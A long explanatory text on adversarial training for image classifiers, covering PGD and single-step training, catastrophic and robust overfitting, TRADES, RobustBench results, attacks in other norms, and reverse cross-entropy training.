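To classify the training images, a network needs a boundary that separates points. Adversarial training with an L-infinity budget turns each point into a box, and separating boxes can take a much more complicated boundary. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the size of a small network. The smallest networks could learn to classify ordinary digits, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%, though clean accuracy rose by about eight percentage points.

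In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 robust models on CIFAR-10 for each of four network designs, using six training methods and ten random seeds. For each design, they counted the training images that all 60 models got wrong. Out of 50,000 images, the count was 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small design, 5,217 for ResNet-18, and 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10. Since a larger network can learn most of the images that the small one gets wrong, most of them are not mislabelled or impossible to learn.

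### The computing cost

Each PGD step needs a pass forwards and backwards through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training step. Seven PGD steps and one weight update should therefore take about eight times as long as ordinary training. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured these training times on two graphics processors:

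| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2 hours | 17.7 hours |
| One-step PGD | 2.9 hours (2.3×) | 39.8 hours (2.2×) |
| Seven-step PGD | 9.1 hours (7.4×) | 127.5 hours (7.1×) |

Adversarial training takes more computation than standard training, and the multiple grows with the number of steps used to generate each adversarial example. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which used ten steps on CIFAR-10, puts the typical multiple at more than ten. This is why researchers have long tried to make do with a single step.

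### Single-step training and label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet using single-step attacks. They replaced half of each batch with adversarial images and gave those images less weight in the loss. They also chose a random perturbation budget for each image, up to 16/255, because networks trained with a fixed budget became robust only to changes of that size. Their preferred attack took one step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability.

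Training on a single-step attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 raised accuracy under that attack from 27.2% to 74.5%. Under an iterated version of the attack, the trained network's accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. Under iterated FGSM, the trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, with 23.5% accuracy compared with 26.4%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated attacks but saw no benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues later made multi-step training work on the smaller MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

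Kurakin and colleagues also noticed that networks trained with FGSM could classify FGSM images more accurately than the originals, which they called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to construct its change, so the change can reveal the label. In the linear example, FGSM adds (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) to every image of one class and (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) to every image of the other. A more flexible network could learn to recognise these two patterns and ignore the picture. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, trained with FGSM, correctly classified 90.3% of ordinary images, 95.1% of FGSM images, and none of the images altered by seven-step PGD.

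Label leaking disappears if the attack uses the network's own predicted label or a target class instead of the true label. Iterated attacks also avoid it, presumably because their changes are harder to predict. But preventing label leaking doesn't make single-step training robust. The ImageNet network that scored 3.0% had trained with an attack that never used the true label.

### Catastrophic overfitting

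Single-step training became popular again when Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that a random starting point could make it effective. Their method picks a random point within the budget, takes one FGSM step from there, and clips the result back to the budget. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255 and tested them using 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The L2 lengths in the table below are approximate and assume that the starting point is unrelated to the direction of the step.

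| Starting point | Step size | L2 length of the change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.0% |
| Random | 8/255 | 1.42 | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 1.54 | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 1.74 | 0.0% |

Training with the 10/255 step took 12 minutes. In Wong and colleagues' comparison, seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.7%, although they describe the faster method as just as effective.

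The two failures in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against PGD collapses, often to zero, while the network still does well against the single-step attack it trained on. FGSM relies on the loss rising linearly to the edge of the budget. Training can break this linearity by making the loss low at the exact points where FGSM lands and leaving it high at points in between, where PGD can still find it. FGSM then no longer produces useful training images.

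*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a random start helps because it shortens the average change, and the straight-line approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. In the table, both failures have the full length of 1.74, which fits this explanation. The paper also found that random starts stop working at larger budgets. They can also fail when training runs longer. In the CIFAR-10 runs of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only postponed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the training set to the 70th.

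The simplest fix is to stop training before it collapses. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead tried switching to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. This produced a robust network even without random starts, although training collapsed and recovered several times. The paper concludes that the ability to recover matters more than the random start.

Other repairs are meant to keep the single step accurate. GradAlign penalizes differences between the gradients at the original and altered images, which keeps the loss closer to a straight line between them. N-FGSM strengthens the changes and doesn't clip them back to the budget. Some methods learn a good starting point for each image or reuse changes from earlier passes. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews these repairs and argues that they still don't adequately explain why the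 collapse happens.

### Robust overfitting

Training against multi-step PGD has a slower problem, called robust overfitting, which Lee and Chung credit Rice and colleagues (2020) with identifying. Robust accuracy on the test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this occurs even when the attack still works properly. The network has learned to resist attacks on the training images in ways that don't carry over to new ones.

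The usual remedy is to check robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keep the version of the network that scores highest. Goodwin and colleagues did this in their 150-pass runs. Their seven-step CIFAR-10 network reached its best result after 6.4 of the 9.1 hours, or roughly the 105th pass, shortly after a planned cut in the learning rate. Stopping there would have saved almost a third of the computing time.

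Lee and Chung attribute robust overfitting mainly to the training images that a given network can't learn robustly. The loss on those images stays high after the network has learned the others, so they dominate later updates. The network can then reduce that loss only by memorising accidental details, and an attacker can exploit its sensitivity to those details in new images. To test this, they built CIFAR-10 training sets containing between 0% and 20% of such images. As the share rose, the gap between robust training and test accuracy widened. They also proved that the mechanism operates in a two-layer network, though their proof assumes that the network can't use one of the features.

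### TRADES

The min-max objective uses only altered images and offers no direct way to choose between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues split the robust error, the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error is the share of images that the network gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share of images that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for a permitted change to flip the label. The classifier that got 900 of 1,000 images right before PGD flipped 400 of them has a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of at least 40%.

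Their method, TRADES, has a separate loss term for each part. In the common version for several classes, the objective is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $p(x)$ and $p(x')$ are the probabilities that the network assigns to the original and altered images. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the original image. The second penalises differences between the network's outputs for the two images, whether or not its original answer was right.

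The classifier gives the truck photograph probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 for truck, car and ship, so the cross-entropy loss is 0.35. Suppose an attack changes the logits from 2, 1 and −1 to 1.5, 1.5 and −1. The probabilities become 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039, and the divergence is about 0.107. With $1/\lambda = 6$, a setting that Zhang and colleagues used, the second term is 0.64 and the total loss is 0.99. The min-max objective would use only the altered image's cross-entropy, which is −log 0.480 = 0.73.

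The attack in step 2 of the training loop now maximises the divergence instead of the cross-entropy. The divergence is at its minimum at the original image, so its gradient there is zero and a search starting from that image would never move. TRADES therefore adds a little random noise to the image before the search begins.

The number $1/\lambda$ controls the balance between the two terms. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, raising it from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD from 44.7% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7%. At the extreme, a network could eliminate the second term by giving every image the same probabilities. Its predictions would then never change under attack, but it could not tell one class from another.

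The divergence may be a poor choice when there are many classes. *THAT* (2021) argues that classes with tiny probabilities then together dominate the penalty, although they hardly matter to the prediction. It instead compares the networks' internal feature vectors for the two images.

### Extra images and larger networks

The second term of TRADES doesn't contain the label, so it can use unlabelled images. Zhang and colleagues pointed this out, and several groups developed the idea in 2019. In robust self-training, an ordinary classifier labels a large collection of unlabelled images, and adversarial training then uses them alongside the original training set. Some of the labels will be wrong, but the network learns to keep its predictions stable around many more images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that in the simple setting of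 linear regression without noise, robust self-training removes the tradeoff between ordinary and robust error.

Synthetic images can provide extra training data when no suitable unlabelled collection exists. A generative model, such as a diffusion model, learns from the training images and produces new ones. A classifier labels the new images if necessary, and each training batch mixes real and generated images. The attack and the loss can stay the same. Robust overfitting occurs when the network reduces its training loss by memorising details, and more varied images make this harder.

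Larger networks suit this approach because they have the capacity to fit more images robustly. However, a network that takes twice as long per pass also takes twice as long for each PGD step, and a larger training set needs more updates, so the increases in training time multiply. Anyone without the computing power for this can use the newer alternatives, which start from a network that someone else has already trained.

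### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarial distillation trains a small network, the student, to match the probabilities given by a larger robust network, the teacher. The student still trains on images altered by an attack, but its target for a photograph of a truck might be 80% truck and 15% car instead of just "truck". The student should therefore gain some of the teacher's robustness while needing less computation to run.

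Lee and Chung compared publicly available robust models as teachers and found that more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students. They trace this to the images that the student can't learn. A large teacher may be very confident about these images because it can use features that the student can't represent. Its targets are then almost the same as ordinary labels, and the student memorises the images. An uncertain teacher's targets don't push the student to fit these images.

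Lee and Chung tested five distillation methods with two teachers, one confident on the difficult images and one uncertain, with an average entropy of 1.88 out of a possible 2.30. Between its peak and the end of training, the students' robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points with the confident teacher and 0.5 points with the uncertain one. The uncertain teacher's students also had about ten points higher final accuracy under AutoAttack. Lee and Chung therefore recommend choosing a teacher by its entropy on the difficult images. A single adversarially trained reference model is enough to identify those images.

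### Fine-tuning a small share of the weights

Another approach starts with a network already trained on ordinary images and adversarially trains only a small number of weights. A common tool is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices added to the network. AdvLoRA (2025) adapts LoRA for adversarial training. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) argue that LoRA restricts the updates in the wrong way. They found that 5% of the weights in an image transformer accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Their method, SAFT, identifies these weights in one pass through the data, then trains only them.

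On CIFAR-10 with the transformer ViT-B, accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.6% with SAFT, 41.2% when all weights were trained, and 38.6% with LoRA. On the other two transformers in the main comparison, SAFT was two to three points behind full training. Its advantage over LoRA was larger on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, with 14.3% against 4.9%. Accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 44.4% to 25.4% when Wang and colleagues instead used gradients on unaltered images to choose which 5% of the weights to train.

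SAFT reduced peak memory on ViT-B from 6.6 to 5.6 gigabytes, but a training step took as long as with full training. The attack still needs repeated passes through the whole network, and the method computes gradients for every weight before discarding most of those gradients.

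## Where adversarial training protects and where it fails

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist image changes within one perturbation budget, measured in one norm. Its gains within that budget have held up against years of stronger attacks, and *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still counts it among the most effective defences. The min-max objective guarantees nothing outside the budget, where any remaining protection depends on the kind of change.

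### Attacks inside the training budget

Mądry and colleagues tested each of their networks with the L-infinity budget they had used to train it, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. For comparison, an ordinary network of the same MNIST design classified only 6.4% of digits correctly after FGSM. The adversarially trained networks had these accuracies:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
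| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, strongest version | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |
| Best attack transferred from a retrained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The paper calls the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

For the Carlini-Wagner row, Mądry and colleagues used PGD to maximise that attack's loss on the logits within the budget, whereas the original attack searches for the smallest L2 change. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) similarly reports a "C&W" accuracy from 30 steps of 0.8/255 each within a budget of 8/255. In a paper on adversarial training, "C&W" can therefore mean a fixed-budget test that is much closer to PGD than to the original attack.

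On adversarially trained networks, the logit loss did slightly worse than cross-entropy on both datasets, although using logits had made a huge difference on ordinary networks. This is probably because adversarially trained networks have a less saturated softmax, which leaves cross-entropy with a usable gradient. Croce and colleagues found that most networks trained for L-infinity robustness are underconfident, meaning that their accuracy is higher than their confidence.

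### What AutoAttack found later

Mądry and colleagues published their networks and invited others to attack them. After years of work on better attacks, RobustBench now lists the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack as 44.04%, less than two percentage points below the original 45.8%.

Other defences on the same list did much worse. Four classified between 89% and 94% of unaltered images correctly but had robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%. The model whose robust accuracy fell to 7.40% with more restarts had a published claim of 52.4%.

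Even 44.04% is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. For one small network on the list, the true value is known to within 0.4 points, because its designers trained it so that they could prove its robustness. The proof covers 32.24% of the test images, and the network still classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. This training also left the network with low accuracy on unaltered images, at 44.73%.

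### The best results now

The table below shows how the CIFAR-10 figures on RobustBench have risen at a budget of 8/255 (TRADES used a slightly smaller budget, 0.031). In a name such as WideResNet-34-10, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to a basic design.

| Year | Training | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.0% |
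| 2018 | PGD | WideResNet-34-10 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08% |
| 2019 | With unlabelled real images | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.53% |
| 2021 | With 100 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.10% |
| 2023 | With 50 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% |
| 2024 | With 300 million synthetic images | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% |

The network in the last row was still at the top of the list in April 2026. The number of weights grows roughly with the depth times the square of the width, so this network has seven or eight times as many weights as the 2018 one.

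Network size and training data both affect the score. The 2021 paper in the table trained three networks with 100 million synthetic images each. An 18-layer network reached 58.50%, a WideResNet-28-10 63.38%, and the WideResNet-70-16 66.10%. The best score without additional images of either kind is 58.09%, more than 15 points below the top score. That entry also used a smaller network than the top entry, so the difference isn't due to data alone.

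The second entry shows why the list has a separate column for the best known attack. It is the top network with an added operation that removes small variations from the internal features. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, which would be a record. But an attack that replaces the operation's gradient with an approximate one reduces the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the addition.

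The top network classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, but an attacker can still change its prediction from right to wrong on about one test image in five. More classes make the problem harder. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes, the network that RobustBench ranked first in April 2026 had a robust accuracy of 42.66% under the strongest known attack. It was a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images.

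### DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner without a budget

An attack with no limit on the size of the change should succeed on any network, because it can turn a photograph of a truck into a photograph of a ship, which a good network will label "ship". DeepFool and the standard Carlini-Wagner attack have no such limit, so they should succeed nearly 100% of the time on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The useful measure of robustness to these attacks is the distance between the original image and the altered one.

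Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, measured the robustness of eight CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows median L-infinity distances for four of them, and their accuracies at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. BIM, the basic iterative method, is PGD without the random start. NATTACK is a black-box attack that uses only the network's output probabilities, with up to 20,000 queries per image. ADP trains several networks together and encourages their predictions to differ, without using adversarial examples.

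| Network | DeepFool distance | BIM distance | DeepFool accuracy | BIM accuracy | NATTACK accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD training | 0.040 | 0.030 | 56.5% | 48.3% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 0.047 | 0.037 | 60.6% | 56.8% | 55.8% |
| ADP | 0.016 | 0.008 | 28.7% | 12.2% | 2.4% |

DeepFool typically fooled the ordinary network with a change smaller than one brightness step in an 8-bit image (0.0039 on a 0-to-1 scale), but it needed a change of about ten steps to fool the PGD-trained network. By this measure, adversarial training moved the decision boundary roughly 13 times farther from the images.

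DeepFool also overestimated the robustness of the trained networks. For the network trained with PGD, its median distance was a third larger than BIM's, and accuracy under DeepFool was eight points higher than under BIM. Even FGSM was slightly more effective than DeepFool against this network, reducing accuracy to 56.0%.

The NATTACK column is a check for gradient masking, because NATTACK is a black-box attack that doesn't use gradients. On both adversarially trained networks, it did about as well as BIM, as expected if the gradients are informative. On ADP, it reduced accuracy to 2.4%, compared with 12.2% under BIM, so the gradients were probably a poor guide for the white-box attacks there. Testing with FGSM alone would have missed this, since ADP's accuracy under FGSM was 56.0%, the same as the PGD-trained network's.

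These figures slightly overstate robustness. Croce and colleagues point out that some of Dong and colleagues' results are higher than those in the original papers. For PGD training, Dong and colleagues report 48.3%, compared with 45.8% in the original paper and 44.04% under AutoAttack.

Carlini and Wagner reported an average L2 distance of 0.17 for their attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. That figure is a useful reference point, but it came from one network and one implementation. Before crediting a defence with a larger distance, a tester should run the same attack code, with the same number of steps, on an undefended network of the same design.

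### Attacks transferred from other networks

An attacker without access to the weights does worse. Images that Mądry and colleagues made with PGD on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network hardly affected the adversarially trained one, which classified 86.0% of them correctly. Images made on a second adversarially trained copy hurt it much more, reducing its accuracy to 64.2%. Dong and colleagues saw the same pattern, so they made images on the TRADES network to attack the others, and on the PGD-trained network to attack TRADES. The PGD-trained network's accuracy under these transferred attacks was still at least 70%.

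Croce and colleagues found strong transfer from ordinary to robust networks but poor transfer in the opposite direction. This is hard to reconcile with the other two results, and the difference may come from how each group generated its images or measured success. A defender should still test with images made on another adversarially trained network, since a capable attacker could train one.

### Retraining on stored adversarial examples

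Adversarial training creates new adversarial examples at every update. A procedure that uses less compute is to attack the trained network once, add the resulting images to the training set with their correct labels, and train again. The retrained network usually classifies those images well, which can be mistaken for robustness.

The earlier two-input example shows how retraining can correct a stored adversarial example but add little protection against new ones. The nearest boundary was 0.4 away, and DeepFool's overshoot placed the adversarial example at 0.408. Suppose retraining moves that boundary to 0.45. The stored example is now on the correct side, so accuracy on it rises from 0% to 100%. But a new run of DeepFool only has to move the input 0.459, about 12% further than before.

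In *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) found that retraining a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial images protected it against stored adversarial images but not against new attacks on the retrained network. DeepFool initially fooled their network on 99% of images. They added 50,000 DeepFool images to the 50,000 originals and retrained. The new network correctly classified 90.13% of a separate set of stored DeepFool images, close to its 92.02% on unaltered images, but running DeepFool again on the retrained network still succeeded on 99% of images. With the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, aimed at the least likely class, the network correctly classified 90.80% of stored images, and a new attack fooled it 99% of the time. The results on TinyImageNet followed the same pattern.

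Thakur and colleagues explain that the second attack could use the gradients of the retrained network. Their result clearly shows that accuracy on stored images is almost no guide to accuracy under a new attack. It is weaker evidence that retraining achieved nothing, because neither attack limits how much it can change an image, so both should succeed even against a robust network. Only the distances between the original and altered images could show whether the second attack needed larger changes.

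Retraining did help against a third attack, in which the attacker uses a separate neural network to produce one pattern and adds it to every image. On CIFAR-10, retraining on 50,000 such images cut the fooling rate from 82% to 13%, and retraining on only 9,000 cut it to 26%. A network can learn to ignore one pattern, but DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner calculate a new change for each image and network.

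In an earlier, similar experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks for five more passes on stored DeepFool images alone, then measured the distance by attacking the new networks with DeepFool. The average distance rose by 50% on MNIST and by about 40% for the better of two CIFAR-10 networks. For that CIFAR-10 network, this would be a rise from 2.3% of the image's L2 length to a little over 3%. The gain is very small next to the thirteenfold increase from full adversarial training, though the comparison is rough because that increase was measured in a different norm and on a different network. The gain was also measured with the same attack that had supplied the training images.

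Training on stored FGSM images sometimes made the networks less robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the FGSM changes were too large, and tested this by multiplying the DeepFool changes by two and three before training. The network became less robust as the multiple increased. On MNIST, a large enough change can turn a 1 into something that looks like a 7, and training then teaches the network the wrong label.

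They also used both FGSM and DeepFool to measure one network's robustness as it trained on FGSM images. FGSM overestimated the improvement and did not show an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

### Larger budgets

Mądry and colleagues also attacked their networks with perturbation budgets other than the one used in training. With smaller budgets, accuracy was the same or better. On MNIST, accuracy fell sharply soon after the budget passed the training value of 0.3. The min-max objective does not train the network to resist even slightly larger changes, and the network's robustness seems to end very close to the training limit.

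Every defence fails when the budget is large enough. In tests by Dong and colleagues, iterated attacks reduced the accuracy of all eight CIFAR-10 networks to zero as the budget grew. No training could prevent this in the L-infinity norm, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can make all images identical by setting every pixel to mid-grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing. An earlier paper reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 after testing only with FGSM, and Mądry and colleagues use this argument to show that the attack must have failed.

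The ranking of two defences can also reverse as the perturbation budget changes. In Dong and colleagues' white-box tests, TRADES was more robust than PGD training at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but less robust at 0.15.

### Other norms

A linear classifier shows how little an L-infinity guarantee says about L2 changes. If the margin is $m$ and the weights are $w$, the distances to the boundary in the two norms are

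$$d_\infty = \frac{m}{\|w\|_1}, \qquad d_2 = \frac{m}{\|w\|_2}$$

so the L2 distance is $\|w\|_1 / \|w\|_2$ times the L-infinity distance. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, that ratio can be anything from 1 to 55.4. Suppose the boundary is exactly 8/255 away in the L-infinity norm. If all the weights have the same size, it is 1.74 away in L2, well outside the usual budget of 0.5. If one input has all the weight, it is only 0.031 away, and an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 has sixteen times the necessary length.

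In practice, some of the protection carries over to other norms. Dong and colleagues found that the PGD-trained networks, though trained for the L-infinity norm, were also among the most robust under L2 attacks. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network kept quite good accuracy under L2 changes of up to 4.5, which is enough to turn 20 pixels from black to white. Some of the resulting digits could confuse a person. They measured this with PGD alone, so the reported accuracy is an upper bound, and an attack that doesn't rely on gradients might find smaller changes that fool the network.

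### Training for several norms

The direct reply is to include several kinds of change in the inner maximisation. If $S_1, \dots, S_k$ are the sets of changes permitted under each norm, training becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i}\, \max_{\delta \in S_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

One way to train against several norms is to run a separate attack for each and train on whichever altered image has the highest loss. With three norms and seven steps per attack, each training update takes about 22 passes through the network, compared with 8 for a single norm. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* instead runs a single attack that compares the options for each norm at each step and takes the one that increases the loss most.

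The test is also harder to pass, since an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose the network classifies 500 of 1,000 images correctly under the L-infinity attack and 600 under the L2 attack. The combined robust accuracy can't exceed 50%, and it could be as low as 10% if no image is misclassified under both attacks. The network also has no guarantee of robustness to kinds of change that weren't included in its training.

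### Rotations and patches

Small rotations and shifts can change pixel values by far more than the L-infinity budget allows. Suppose the truck has a white cab with a brightness of 230 against a dark background of 40. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel changes values along the cab's edge by 190, while the budget allows 8. A person sees the same truck, but by the usual norms the new image is very far from the old one.

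An adversarial patch, such as a sticker on the side of the truck, instead makes a large change to a small area. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers 75 of the 3,072 values, less than 3% of the image. The attacker can set those values to anything, so the L-infinity norm of the change can reach 1 and the L2 norm 8.7, both far above the budgets used in training.

A classifier has to be trained and tested separately for resistance to adversarial patches and to combinations of norms. Croce and colleagues name both as possible additions to their benchmark and warn that a good score on it doesn't guarantee that a model is safe to deploy.

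### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

Noise, blur, bad weather and heavy compression also degrade photographs, without any attacker. Researchers test classifiers on such images using CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with many kinds of corruption at several levels of severity. The score is the average accuracy across all kinds and levels, so it measures performance under typical rather than worst-case corruption.

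Croce and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks, particularly those trained for the L2 norm, tended to do significantly better on corrupted images than ordinary networks. But other methods do better still. In August 2025, two entries shared first place on the RobustBench list for corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with 92.78% accuracy. One was a group of networks with 95% of their weights removed. The other combined several kinds of data augmentation with added noise. Someone worried only about bad weather therefore has little reason to use adversarial training.

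The protection also extends to new photographs. Croce and colleagues found that networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher robust accuracy on two other collections with the same ten classes.

A common way to recognise images that belong to none of the ten classes is to check whether the network's highest probability is unusually low. Croce and colleagues tested this with images of house numbers, textures and the classes of CIFAR-100. Networks trained for L-infinity robustness were worse than ordinary networks at telling these images from images of the ten classes, while networks trained for L2 robustness were about as good as ordinary ones.

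### Differences between classes

Robust accuracy also varies widely between classes, which a single overall figure doesn't show. For the L-infinity networks on RobustBench, Croce and colleagues found that classes with high clean accuracy generally had high robust accuracy too. "Deer" was an exception, losing far more accuracy under attack than its clean accuracy would suggest. It didn't show this unusually large drop in networks trained and tested with the L2 norm, so its features may be especially sensitive to small changes spread over the whole image.

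They measured the unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes by its average. For example, if the average is 57% and this ratio is 0.3, the standard deviation is 17 points, and a class one standard deviation below the average has a robust accuracy of 40%. An attacker who cares about that class faces a much weaker defence than the average would imply.

The ratio fell steadily as average robust accuracy rose, so robustness varied less between classes in the more robust networks. The training method also had a separate effect. MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images, produced noticeably larger differences between classes than other methods with a similar average robust accuracy of around 57%.

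## How reverse cross-entropy training works

Adversarial training alters the images and keeps cross-entropy as the loss, while reverse cross-entropy (RCE) training changes only the loss. RCE training teaches a network to give the true class the lowest probability and all the other classes equal probabilities, then flips the sign of the logits, which turns the network into a normal classifier. On ordinary images, the wrong classes should then have nearly equal probabilities, so clearly unequal probabilities among them can be a sign of an attack.

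### The reverse label

Cross-entropy compares the network's probabilities with a label vector that has a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere. Pang, Du and Zhu (2017), in *Robust Deep Learning via Reverse Cross-Entropy Training and Thresholding Test*, an early version of *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, replace it with a reverse label. This has a zero for the true class $y$ and $1/(L-1)$ for each of the others, where $L$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, each wrong class gets 1/9. The loss is the cross-entropy between the reverse label and the network's probabilities $p_i$:

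$$L_{\text{RCE}}(x, y) = -\frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{i \neq y} \log p_i$$

The true class doesn't appear in the sum, but the probabilities have to add up to one, so raising the true class's probability lowers the total left for the wrong classes. For a given total, the sum of logarithms is highest when the wrong classes share it equally. The loss is therefore lowest at the reverse label, where it equals $\log(L-1)$. With ten classes that is 2.20, so the RCE loss never gets close to zero.

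Pang and colleagues call the trained network a "liar" classifier because it ranks the true class last. To get a prediction, they negate the logits before the softmax. Each probability is proportional to $e^{z_i}$, so negating the logits replaces each probability with its reciprocal, rescaled so that they sum to one. Suppose the reverse network gives the truck photograph probabilities of 0.042 for truck, 0.114 for car and 0.844 for ship. The reciprocals are about 23.8, 8.8 and 1.2, and rescaling gives 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, which match the ordinary network's predictions.

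Negating the logits requires no further training. It can be done by flipping the signs of the last layer's weights, so the final network has the same architecture as one trained with cross-entropy.

Unlike cross-entropy, RCE depends on how the network divides the truck photograph's remaining probability of 0.295 between car and ship. RCE is 1.17 for the uneven split above and 0.79 for an even split. Its minimum with three classes is log 2, or 0.69.

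### What the gradient does

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which introduced label smoothing, gives a simple rule for the gradient of cross-entropy against any target. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* shows that the gradient for each logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability. Putting in the ordinary label and the reverse label gives

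$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_y - 1 & i = y \\ p_i & i \neq y \end{cases} \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{RCE}}}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_y & i = y \\ p_i - \frac{1}{L-1} & i \neq y \end{cases}$$

Gradient descent on cross-entropy always lowers the logit of every wrong class, and the logits of the most probable wrong classes fall fastest. RCE training always lowers the true class's logit, which becomes a rise when the logits are later negated. It raises a wrong class's logit if that class's probability is below its equal share and lowers it if the probability is above that share.

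For the truck photograph, these are the pushes on the final logits, after negation in the case of RCE:

| Logit | Cross-entropy | RCE |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | +0.295 | +0.042 |
| Car | −0.259 | −0.386 |
| Ship | −0.035 | +0.344 |

In this example, both losses start from the same predictions, but cross-entropy mostly separates truck from car, while reverse cross-entropy (RCE) mostly evens out the scores for car and ship. To do this, RCE raises the score for ship, even though ship is plainly wrong.

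### A ten-class example and Theorem 2

Suppose a reverse network with ten classes gives the true class a probability of 0.001 and each other class 0.111. The reciprocals are 1,000 for the true class and about 9.01 for each of the nine others, for a total of about 1,081. After negation, the true class has a probability of 1,000/1,081, or about 0.925, and each wrong class has about 0.008.

An error of 0.001 in the reverse network has become an error of 0.075 in the prediction. Theorem 2 in Pang and colleagues' paper limits how large this growth can be. Take a training image for which every probability from the reverse network is within $\alpha$ of the reverse label, with $\alpha$ much smaller than $1/L$. Writing $\hat{p}$ for the probabilities after negation, the theorem has two parts:

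$$1 - \hat{p}_y \le \alpha (L-1)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{p}_j \le \alpha (L-1)^2 \;\text{ for } j \neq y$$

$$|\hat{p}_j - \hat{p}_k| \le 2\alpha^2 (L-1)^2 \quad \text{for any two wrong classes } j, k$$

In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.001 and $(L-1)^2$ is 81, so the first part allows an error of up to 0.081. The actual error of 0.075 is just below that limit.

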